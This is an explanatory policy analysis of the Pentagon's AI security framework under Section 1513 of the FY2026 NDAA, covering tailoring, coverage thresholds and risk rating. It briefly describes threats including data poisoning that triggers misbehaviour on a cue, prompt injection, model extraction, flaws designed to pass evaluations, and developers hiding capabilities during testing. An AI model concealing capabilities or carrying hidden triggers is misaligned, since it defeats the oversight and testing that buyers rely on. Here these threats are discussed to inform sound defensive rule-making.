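# Tailoring security rules for government-bought AI systems across development, deployment, storage and transport

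## What the law asks for and the terms needed to read it

Governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies also set security rules for those companies, such as who may enter a data center, how a company encrypts its disks and how soon it must report a break-in. In the United States, the central provision is Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defense policy act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. In Section 1513, Congress ordered the Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Pentagon and, since 2025, the Department of War) to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then bind its contractors to that framework. Unusually, Congress also required that, as far as practicable, the requirements be "narrowly tailored" to the specific technology a company holds and vary with the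 work the company does on it.

The instruction is easier to understand if one knows that an AI system has several parts. The central part is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The system also includes source code, training data, the methods the developer worked out along the way, and the software that tests whether the model can be trusted. These parts rarely stay in one place. An AI company may train a model in its own data center, a contractor may then adjust it on military data, a cloud provider may host the result, and another firm may install it on a military network. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, warned that policymakers easily focus on one kind of data and later abandon it for another, although the supply chain contains many kinds at once.

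A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. A saboteur can slip corrupted examples into the training data, an attack called data poisoning, to teach the model to misread a certain kind of image or misbehave on a cue. The buyer may see nothing wrong until the cue arrives. Buying a system from an outside company adds to the risk. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which the Army uses to analyze satellite imagery and drone footage. Because the software company Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army, the Army has less reason to develop the skill to understand and reduce the system's risks.

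Security specialists classify such harms by the property that fails: confidentiality (keeping something secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping it usable). The parts of one system can differ in how much they need each property. The weights of an open-weight model aren't secret, since anyone may download them, but a swapped or altered copy still does damage. A closed model's weights may be the company's most valuable secret, while much of the training text came from the public web.

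A control is a single security measure. A baseline is a standard set of controls that applies before any adjustment, and tailoring means adding, removing or adjusting controls in a baseline to fit a particular system, task or risk. Congress asked for tailoring in Section 1513, but it also asked for general rules and the reuse of existing ones, which work against tailoring.

### The rulebooks already in place

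The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, publishes a series of computer security documents called Special Publication 800, or SP 800. Two of them matter most in defense contracting. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for federal systems, with ready-made baselines for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. SP 800-171 is a much shorter list for companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. NIST itself cannot require contractors to follow either list.

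That power comes from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Pentagon's own rules to the purchasing regulation that federal agencies share. DFARS contains standard clauses that contracting officers put into contracts, and these clauses bind a company once it signs. One clause already requires contractors with controlled unclassified information on their networks to follow SP 800-171 and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

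For years the Pentagon largely took contractors' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks compliance at three levels. At Level 1, a company assesses itself against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, often with an outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at the most capable attackers, and the government does the assessment. The Pentagon finalized the scheme only in autumn 2025, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of the rollout in July 2026.

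CMMC applies to companies that handle certain categories of regulated government information. A developer that trained its model on public text and its own code may therefore hold weights of great military interest that CMMC does not cover. Extending CMMC to AI, as Congress had in mind, requires covering a kind of asset that the scheme was not built around, not only adding a few controls.

### Section 1513, clause by clause

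AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has a copy of the enacted text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section has two operative parts. Subsection (a) requires the Pentagon to write the framework, and subsection (b) turns the framework into duties for companies. Contractors have no duties under Section 1513 until the Pentagon has written the framework and put it into contracts or some equivalent.

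The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of both physical security and cybersecurity. Congress listed seven. Two concern people, namely the risk from insiders and the training of the Pentagon's workforce. Three concern attacks and accidents: counterfeit parts or poisoned data in the supply chain, deliberate tampering, and the theft or unintended exposure of systems or data. The other two are routine management, such as continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and a review of commercial monitoring products.

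Protection must be proportionate to the national security or foreign policy risks that would follow from the technology "being stolen or tampered with". The price of the contract and the size of the company don't determine the level of protection by themselves. The risk from theft can also differ from the risk from tampering. A foreign intelligence service would gain little by stealing a model that screens cargo manifests at a military port, but it could gain much more by altering the model to clear a particular shipment. A rule-writer who considered only how attractive the system is to thieves would leave it nearly unprotected. The test doesn't cover availability. The Pentagon may still require protection against outages, because the list of relevant aspects is open-ended, but it would have to justify the level of protection on other grounds.

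Congress also required the framework to give priority to the most highly capable AI systems that may interest attackers most, which the Pentagon must identify from risk assessments and threat reporting. For these systems, the strictest tier of requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". A national security system is a legal class of government computer systems that includes those used for intelligence work, codes and ciphers, the command of military forces, weapons, and classified information. These systems follow stricter rules, separate from the ordinary federal ones. The word "similar" leaves the Pentagon some room to reach comparable protection through different controls. Training a frontier model does not by itself make a company the operator of a national security system in the legal sense. The section sets an approximate level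 of protection only for this strictest tier.

The next sentence of the statute complicates this. Additional requirements for the top tier should, "to the extent feasible", be general ones that suit all of the Pentagon's software, though they may contain components specific to highly capable AI. Congress also told the Pentagon to draw on documents such as the NIST series and to extend its existing frameworks, such as CMMC, both "to the maximum extent feasible". Crowell & Moring described extending existing frameworks more firmly than Congress did, as something the new framework "must" do. Congress's qualifier lets the Pentagon depart from CMMC if it proves unsuitable, although "maximum" leaves little room to do so.

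Subsection (b) extends the framework to companies. The Secretary of Defense must amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", to require covered entities to carry out the framework's best practices. A DFARS amendment is the obvious route, but the wording also allows quicker instruments, such as a department-wide contract term. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell which it will choose.

Under the law's next sentence, on tailoring, requirements "shall, to the extent practicable, be narrowly tailored" to the specific technologies that a covered entity develops, deploys, stores or hosts, and "shall be calibrated accordingly" to the different tasks involved. These are separate duties. Tailoring to the technology means that the developer of a small forecasting model should not face the same requirements as the developer of a leading language model. Calibration to the task means that two companies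 working on the same language model may face different requirements, because the company that trains it faces different dangers from the company that rents out the servers. "To the extent practicable" appears only with the duty to tailor, and the duty to calibrate has its own "shall". A court might well apply the qualifier to both duties, since "accordingly" links them, but a cautious rule-writer would treat the duty to calibrate as the stricter one.

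Subsection (b) also requires the Secretary to consider costs and benefits to the Pentagon and to the country's security and "technological leadership", and to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefit of lower risk. To the extent feasible, the requirements must also allow for a transparent "trade space analysis", an engineering term for comparing competing requirements to see how much of one the buyer gives up to get more of another. Congress set no threshold and left the method and result of the weighing to the Pentagon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, judged that the provision is at least as much about reducing risk as about avoiding delay, which seems right given how much of subsection (a) deals with threats.

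Two definitions set the law's scope. "Covered artificial intelligence and machine learning technology" (covered AI technology) means an AI system acquired by the Pentagon and all the components involved in building and deploying it. These include source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, development data, and the software for evaluating trustworthiness. A "covered entity" is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. "All associated components" is broad, while "acquired" and "agreement" are narrow, so there will be disputes about what the law covers, for instance over subcontractors that never sign anything with the Pentagon.

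### What "narrowly tailored" means

The phrase "narrowly tailored" comes from American constitutional law. When a government restricts a fundamental right or sorts people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and has narrowly tailored the measure to that interest. A measure fails if it covers much conduct unrelated to the problem.

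The test is stricter still when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government must then use the least restrictive means that would work. The Supreme Court applied this test in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Congress had required cable operators to scramble adult channels completely or confine them to late-night hours, so that children would not catch stray pictures or sound. The Court struck the rule down because blocking the channels for any household that asked was an available and less restrictive alternative.

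Courts also use "narrowly tailored" for a milder test. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a New York City rule that required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The rule limited noise regardless of what anyone sang or said. The Court called it narrowly tailored, even though a less intrusive rule might have worked, because it served a substantial interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

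Under the strict version, the Pentagon would have to show for every requirement, and perhaps for every contractor, that no lighter requirement would do. Section 1513 probably demands much less. Companies have no constitutional right to a defense contract on terms they like, and a security clause in a contract does not ordinarily restrict speech or any other fundamental right. Congress also softened the duty with "to the extent practicable", a qualification found in no constitutional test. Section 1513 requires the requirements to fit the technology and the tasks, whereas a constitutional court asks whether a restriction fits its purpose. Congress has also spelled out the strict version elsewhere. In the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, it told courts that their orders to prisons must be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary and be the least intrusive means, and Section 1513 contains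 no similar language.

A contractor that objected to a clause could argue, however, that "narrowly tailored" must mean more than "reasonable", or Congress would have written "reasonable". Courts often presume that when Congress borrows a legal term of art, it adopts the term's established meaning, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The contractor probably would not persuade a court to apply the full constitutional test, for the reasons above, but it could win a weaker requirement. The agency would likely have to take differences between technologies seriously, tailor its rules to them where that is workable, and explain on the record why a uniform rule applies where it does. Grouping systems into a few tiers should satisfy that duty, but a single list of rules for every AI contractor, issued without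 explanation, would be open to challenge.

### How the wording developed, and the missing word "transport"

Section 1513 began in the Senate, where the Armed Services Committee voted 26 to 1 on July 9, 2025 to advance its defense bill and reported it as S. 2296 on July 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. That week, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (Friedman, 2025), in the trade publication Inside Defense, highlighted the AI provision. It was Section 1627 by the time the full Senate passed the bill on October 9, and GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes it as procurement requirements that address insider threats and supply chain risks. Negotiators kept both this provision and a different one from the House bill, Section 1531. The House Armed Services Committee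 had given Section 1531 the title that Section 1512 of the final law now carries.

Law Insider's *RISK-BASED FRAMEWORK Clause Samples*, a page in a collection of contract and legal language, reproduces a paragraph that closely resembles the proportionality clause of Section 1513. The paragraph looks like draft bill text, but it has no bill number or date, so its place in the legislative history is uncertain. It requires security to be proportional to the risks from a technology "being stolen or made publicly available", including risks to national security, foreign policy, economic stability and public safety. The enacted clause has "tampered with" instead of "made publicly available" and omits the risks to economic stability and public safety.

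Under the draft wording, a rule-writer would have had to consider what happens if a model's weights leak onto the open internet, where criminals as well as states could use them, and to count harm to the general public. The enacted wording narrows that question but adds tampering, since an altered model can do harm even if no one has stolen it. This also makes more sense for open-weight models, because their makers have already published the weights but tampering is still a danger.

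A separate AI security bill focused more on theft than Section 1513 does. According to ExecutiveGov, it covered advanced models whose theft could severely harm national security, including models that match or surpass human experts in cyber operations or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear analysis. The bill thus used capability to determine which models were covered, while Section 1513 covers whatever AI the Pentagon buys and uses capability only to rank those systems.

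The enacted wording lists development, deployment, storage and hosting in both the tailoring clause and the definition of a covered entity, but it has no term for transport. Yet components have to be moved for a system to work. The developer copies weights from the computers that trained the model to the computers that will run it. If those computers are on a classified network with no internet connection, someone has to carry the files across on a physical device or pass them through a guarded gateway, and do so again for every update. During the transfer, neither the sender's nor the receiver's locks and alarms protect the files. A thief who intercepts a drive gets the same weights as one who breaks into the data center, and a saboteur who alters the files on the way can get the receiver's own staff to install the altered version.

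The law's existing wording lets the Pentagon cover most such transfers. Loading a model onto a military network is plausibly part of deploying it, and a drive waiting in a safe between two sites is in storage. The framework must in any case cover supply chain risks, tampering and theft, wherever they occur. A firm hired only for transport is harder to cover, because its agreement may involve none of the listed activities. Its duty would have to come through the contractor that hired it.

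### The neighboring provision, Section 1512

Readers easily confuse Section 1513 with Section 1512, the provision just before it. Section 1512 covers how the Pentagon itself secures and governs the AI it uses (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The Pentagon's own AI security practices | Security duties of companies that supply or handle AI for the Pentagon |
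| Instrument | Department-wide policy | Framework, then DFARS or similar action |
| Dates | Policy within 180 days of enactment; report to Congress by August 31, 2026 | Status update within 180 days; no date for the framework |
| Source of the definition of AI | National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 |

The Section 1512 policy has a more technical list of threats. It includes model serialization attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a model's file so that the code runs when someone loads the model; prompt injection, in which the material a model processes contains hostile instructions; and model extraction, in which an outsider reconstructs a model by querying it many times. The report to Congress must also assess the risk from AI software that Pentagon staff use without authorization and from models by companies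 in foreign countries of concern.

The two provisions overlap in practice. A contractor's model that runs on a Pentagon network falls under both the department's policy for its own systems and the contract rules for its supplier, and the two statutes do not share a definition of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places counterfeit parts, data poisoning and the instruction to extend existing frameworks under Section 1512, but in the enacted text all three belong to Section 1513. The brief also lists two other relevant provisions. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, and Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to build an assessment framework for AI models that includes security requirements.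 Basumallik and colleagues give June 2027 as the deadline for that framework. If the responsible offices do not coordinate, a vendor could face several sets of expectations for one model.

### Where implementation stands

Congress set no deadline for the Section 1513 framework or for the contract rules. The framework must contain its own implementation plan, with timelines, milestones, funding and measures of progress, so the schedule will not be available until the framework is. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when a status update was due to the congressional defense committees.

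That date has passed, as the Washington Examiner commentary *Binders won't stop bullets* noted. The update goes to committees, and Congress did not order it published, so outsiders may not learn whether or when the Pentagon delivered it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework or proposed a DFARS rule under the section by August 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still listed the framework as something to watch. They advised outside experts to look for requests for information, since the Pentagon must seek to work with industry and academia in writing it. A long wait would have a precedent in CMMC, which Crowell & Moring trace to a provision in the fiscal year 2020 defense act. That act became law in December 2019, nearly six years before the scheme took final form.

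Observers disagree about the direction the Pentagon will take. Basumallik and colleagues point to an AI strategy memo that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, which says "speed wins" and calls moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment". They expect the Pentagon to favor speed when it weighs costs, and they want Congress to press it on this. An analysis in Lawfare found more common ground, because Hegseth has also made secure use part of the department's definition of responsible AI. Both readings can be right, since an official may tolerate imperfect alignment, meaning that a model does not quite do what its makers intend, while objecting strongly to a model that someone has stolen or doctored. Still, the pressure for speed is real. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* describes an executive order of June 2, 2026 that promotes AI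 in cyber defense and rejects a licensing regime for AI development. Three days later, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors.

The defense bills for fiscal year 2027 could still change Section 1513. The House committee reported its version, Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 8800* (2026), on June 15, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues' review of the House and Senate drafts mentions provisions on using AI agents at scale and on competition in AI procurement, but no amendment to Section 1513. Section numbers restart every year, so a "Section 1513" in a 2027 bill is a different provision. The most similar provision in the drafts is a program in the House Armed Services Committee text for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. It would produce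 the kind of threat reporting that the Pentagon must use under Section 1513 to determine which systems need the most protection.

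## Deciding which AI systems, components and companies are covered

Rule-writers must decide which systems the rules cover before choosing any controls. Under Section 1513, coverage depends on whether the Pentagon acquired the system. Under other laws and bills, it depends on how much computing went into a model, what the model can do, how much the contract is worth, or how many people use the system. These tests often give different results for the same system, as three hypothetical purchases show.

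### Three hypothetical purchases

The parts model forecasts demand for aircraft spare parts. A contractor with 40 employees trains it on ten years of repair and supply records, which are controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon's supply staff use the forecasts to decide what to stock at each base. The model has about 2 million weights, and training takes one night on a server in the contractor's office. The contract is worth $3 million, and about 900 people use the system in a year.

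The adapted open model answers mechanics' questions about repairs. A mid-sized contractor downloaded an open-weight language model with 70 billion weights, whose maker has no agreement with the Pentagon. The contractor then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on repair manuals and maintenance logs that are also controlled unclassified information. The system runs in a commercial cloud under a $15 million contract, and about 4,000 mechanics use it.

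The frontier model is one of the most capable closed models. A large AI company trained it for commercial customers, still sells access to the public, and installed a copy on a classified network for 150 intelligence analysts under a contract worth up to $200 million. Real purchases are similar. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes four contracts from 2025 worth up to $200 million each, and agreements from May 2026 under which eight companies will put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

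### Who bought the system

The purchase test covers all three systems, even the parts model, which many people would not call AI. Section 1513 uses the fiscal year 2019 definition of AI, which includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve with data. Garcia and Tursman, in a handbook of legal definitions from the policy organization Aspen Digital, say drafters need a boundary that suppliers can't easily evade but that leaves out ordinary software. The 2019 definition leans broad. A simple statistical forecast fitted to past orders would arguably qualify, so the small contractor would not avoid coverage by calling its product "analytics".

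The company could also avoid the rules by keeping the model in its own office and selling the Pentagon a monthly spreadsheet of forecasts. The Pentagon would then be buying information and arguably not an AI system, but a saboteur who altered the model would still leave the same bases short of the same parts.

The purchase test also excludes every model the Pentagon has not bought. The Pentagon left Anthropic, one of the leading developers, out of the May 2026 agreements after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A developer with no Pentagon agreement at all has no duties under Section 1513, even if foreign intelligence services want its weights more than any other developer's.

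### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token, or piece of text, in the training data. By this rule, training the 70-billion-weight base model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 200 million tokens of manuals and logs adds about 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 75,000. The parts model needed perhaps 6 × 10^15 FLOP, about a billionth of the base model's total. A plausible figure for the frontier model is 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

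Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models and so to pose "systemic risk", which brings duties that include cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify which models are general-purpose. The duties have applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover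 or €15 million.

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from AI, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, compares several other thresholds. New York's law, effective in January 2027, covers models that meet both a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. A US Treasury rule prohibits certain investments in Chinese AI at 10^25 FLOP, or at 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. The paper points out that the EU and the US government chose different numbers without explaining either choice.

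*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the main argument for measuring compute, which is that compute correlates with capability and risk, regulators can quantify it early, and outsiders can verify it. SB 53 sets similar criteria for updating its definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, favoring definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that other parties can check.

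But a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The higher threshold only delays the problem. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

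The link between compute and capability is also weakening. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others, that laboratories spend compute on work outside ordinary training runs, and that tools such as web search and coding environments change what a model can do once it is in use. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if developers gain more from computing at the time of use, that could undermine training thresholds and make securing the weights somewhat less important.

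A supplier can stay outside a compute threshold by stopping training just below it, though Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear this would leave models more error-prone than necessary. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes subtler methods. A company can fine-tune an existing model, enlarge one that is already trained, or use more compute when the model runs instead of during training. It can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" and gains much of its ability with a fraction of the compute.

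Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the adapted open model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 25,000 times what the contractor used for fine-tuning. The contractor could change the model's behavior drastically and remain far below the threshold.

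Coverage is harder to determine under SB 53. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, considered whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must add the base model's compute to its own. If so, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure because Alibaba did not disclose its compute. If not, companies that build on powerful open weights would not be covered. Curl would count all the compute but limit the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), probably excludes Airbnb already, because it defines a frontier developer as one that itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. But that reading would also exclude companies that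 adapt powerful open weights without passing the threshold themselves.

Defenders of thresholds think critics exaggerate these problems. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Lawmakers could also count other kinds of compute, or use the threshold only to decide which models need testing. The last option seems the most sensible, because a regulator overseeing a whole industry needs an easy way to choose where to look. The Pentagon needs a threshold less, because it is a customer and can require test results and design details as a condition of sale. Compute gives some idea of how much a thief would save by stealing a model's weights, but almost no idea of how much harm someone could do by altering them.

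### Dangerous capability, contract value and number of users

A rule-writer could instead test what a model can do. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, a presidential executive order includes a voluntary framework of this kind, under which developers may give agencies early access to models that meet classified thresholds for cyber capability. Under SB 53, large developers must set and publish their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A capability test can cover a small, specialized model, such as one that helps design pathogens, even if it falls far below any compute threshold.

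However, a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training, and test results depend on the tester's skill and the tools the model has during the test. A developer could submit a version that refuses the test tasks and restore the ability later, or withhold the tools that make the model dangerous. If the thresholds are classified, a company may not know that it is near one. A capability test also misses models that do important jobs but have no dangerous abilities.

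*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a proposal offered in the House of Representatives, has a broader definition. It covers a model's potential to help build weapons or escape human control, and its vulnerability to theft or corruption for the benefit of a hostile country. Even the parts model could qualify under that wording if a foreign state corrupted it. The breadth does little harm in this proposal, which would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about such risks. But the definition would be too vague to trigger binding security duties, since almost any useful model is vulnerable to some degree.

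Contract value is a much simpler test. The Banks-Gillibrand bill in the Senate, for instance, would apply to AI contractors with Pentagon deals of $100 million or more. This threshold covers the largest suppliers and spares small firms the paperwork, but price is a weak sign of danger. A company might sell a powerful model cheaply to win the customer, or divide one purchase into several contracts of $90 million. Even the frontier model's coverage is uncertain unless the rule specifies whether a $200 million ceiling counts before the Pentagon has spent the money. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed voluntary guidance on insider threats, with no dollar threshold, for any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI for the Pentagon and has access to the models, the development infrastructure or related technical information. Access is a criterion closer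 to the source of the risk, since the harm an insider could do depends more on access than on the employer's revenue.

In Section 1533, the provision on assessing the Pentagon's AI models, Congress made the number of users one test of which systems are covered. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a "major artificial intelligence system" must meet three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is officially high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the Defense Department must use it each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the Department's other functions, a condition that excludes very little. Systems used only for research, development, testing or evaluation don't count. The Pentagon must assess all major systems by January 1, 2028.

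A user count works well for a generative AI tool like GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon has offered to millions of service members, civilians and contractors. But Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, used for highly consequential purposes, might have only a few users, and that the research exclusion leaves out the Pentagon's own most advanced development work. They want Congress to ask how the Department will assess such systems. Their objection is even stronger for security rules, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, however many people use the model. The count is also easy to keep low. An office could keep a system in "testing" for years, or let one AI agent query the model on behalf of a thousand staff, and Section 1533 doesn't define "user" in a way that settles how many users that would be.

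### The three systems under each test

Neither the EU nor California regulates the Pentagon's purchases as such, so a Pentagon rule-writer would only be borrowing their thresholds.

| Test | Parts model | Adapted open model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired by the Pentagon (Section 1513) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | No | No, at 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | No | No | Yes, at 5 × 10^26 |
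| Measured dangerous capability | No | Probably not, depending on the base model | Probably |
| Contract of $100 million or more | No, $3 million | No, $15 million | Yes, if the ceiling counts |
| Major system, with 500 or more users (Section 1533) | Probably, 900 users | Probably, 4,000 users | No, 150 users |

The last row almost reverses the ones above it. Under Section 1533, the Pentagon would have to assess a small forecasting program but could skip the most capable model it owns. The results differ because the tests measure different things. Compute and capability describe the model, contract value describes the supplier's business, and the user count indicates how far the effects of an error might spread. A forecasting error that reaches 900 supply staff can ground aircraft, and none of the tests based on size would detect that risk.

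The adapted open model shows how arbitrary a sharp threshold can be. If the contractor had chosen a base model with 120 billion weights, trained on the same amount of text, its training would have used 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and passed the EU's threshold. The mechanics, the manuals and the damage from a corrupted answer would be the same.

### Hard cases under Section 1513

Section 1513 avoids most of these disputes because it covers every system the Pentagon acquires. The difficulties come from its definitions of components and companies.

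The frontier model's weights are the same on the classified network and in the company's commercial data centers, so a thief who copies them from the less protected site has the military's model. The definition of covered AI technology, in the text that AGORA reproduces, includes the weights "of the trained" system and is not limited to the Pentagon's copy. The definition of a covered entity is narrower. It requires an agreement "under which" the company develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. This company trained its model before the Pentagon bought anything, but it qualifies because it deploys the model under the contract. The tailoring clause refers to technologies that a covered entity has "developed, deployed, stored, or hosted", without repeating "under which". The Pentagon can therefore argue that one qualifying activity brings in the company's other work on the same model.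 The company would reply that Congress never meant one sale to subject its whole commercial business to the rules. Crowell & Moring expects the rules to influence security standards in the general market, which is more likely if the Pentagon's reading prevails.

The base weights of the adapted open model are plainly a component, but their maker has no contract with the Pentagon and so owes it nothing. Any duty to establish that the download is genuine must fall on the contractor, which did not train the base and probably can't obtain its training data. The contractor therefore couldn't follow a rule that required it to secure every component on the statutory list, so the duty has to depend on what each company holds or can check. The law also limits which base a contractor can choose. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* summarizes a separate provision that restricts "covered artificial intelligence",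 which there means products from certain makers, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The act thus uses "covered" both for AI systems that contractors must protect and for others that they must not use.

Training data and methods extend the definition furthest. The parts model's supply records are sensitive, and the contractor already has to protect them as controlled unclassified information. Much of the frontier model's training text is on the public web, yet it is equally "data used in the development of such system". The definition also covers methods, which range from techniques in published papers to unwritten trade secrets that a few employees know and use for every model the company builds. If the company made the Pentagon's model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger, unreleased model, those outputs are development data. The larger model is arguably an "associated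 component" too, so the Pentagon could claim an interest in protecting a model it never bought.

Suppose the cloud company that hosts the adapted open model holds only encrypted files, and the contractor keeps the keys. The cloud company still stores covered technology, because the definition doesn't require it to be able to read the files. Strict background checks on all its staff would achieve little, since it can't leak usable weights, though it could still delete the files or cut off access. If it also runs the model, it may be able to leak usable weights, because a computer normally has to decrypt weights to use them.

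Whether the cloud company is a covered entity depends on who signed its contract. If it deals only with the contractor, it falls outside the definition because it has no agreement with the Pentagon, as does every other subcontractor. A supplier could exploit this by moving its riskiest work to a subsidiary that never signs with the Pentagon. Congress can name subcontractors explicitly. For example, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft program with protected disclosures for subcontractors "at any tier". Section 1513 has no similar words, so it would be legally safer for the Pentagon to make the main contractor pass the duties down by contract than to stretch the definition.

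### From broad coverage to tailoring

Under a law like SB 53, a threshold determines much of who is covered, and a developer below it has no duties as a frontier developer. Section 1513 has no such threshold, so it covers both a 40-person contractor and a frontier developer, along with their weights, code, data, methods and evaluation software. A single set of requirements would be either too weak to protect the frontier model's weights or ruinous for the small contractor. It would also require someone to keep secret a base model that anyone can download.

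After deciding which systems are covered, the rule-writer therefore has to decide what protection each component needs. In the adapted open model, the base weights need protection against alteration but not against copying. The fine-tuned weights need both, because a model can memorize passages from controlled manuals and repeat them. The evaluation software may also need to be kept secret, since a saboteur who knows the tests can design a flaw that passes them. The rejected coverage tests are useful here. Compute and measured capability help estimate what a stolen model is worth to an attacker, and the number of users helps estimate how far the damage from an altered one would spread.

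## Ranking the risks and matching them to security levels

To work out how much protection a component needs, a rule-writer can rate the harm a security failure would cause, decide which attackers the component should withstand, and then choose controls that would stop them. NIST has long had methods for rating harm and choosing controls. The usual scale for attackers comes from RAND, a research organization. Both need adjusting for Pentagon AI contracts, because NIST's ratings don't account for who might attack and RAND's scale covers only theft.

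### Rating the harm

Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, agencies rate each type of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low if a loss would have a "limited" adverse effect, moderate if the effect would be "serious", and high if it would be "severe or catastrophic". An organization can still perform its main functions after a low-rated loss, though noticeably less well. After a high-rated loss, it may be unable to perform one or more of them, or people may die. Only confidentiality can also be rated "not applicable", because public information doesn't need to be kept secret.

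One of NIST's examples, a power plant control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation, resembles an open-weight model. Its sensor readings need no secrecy, but their integrity and availability are rated high. The same system holds routine administrative records, which are rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

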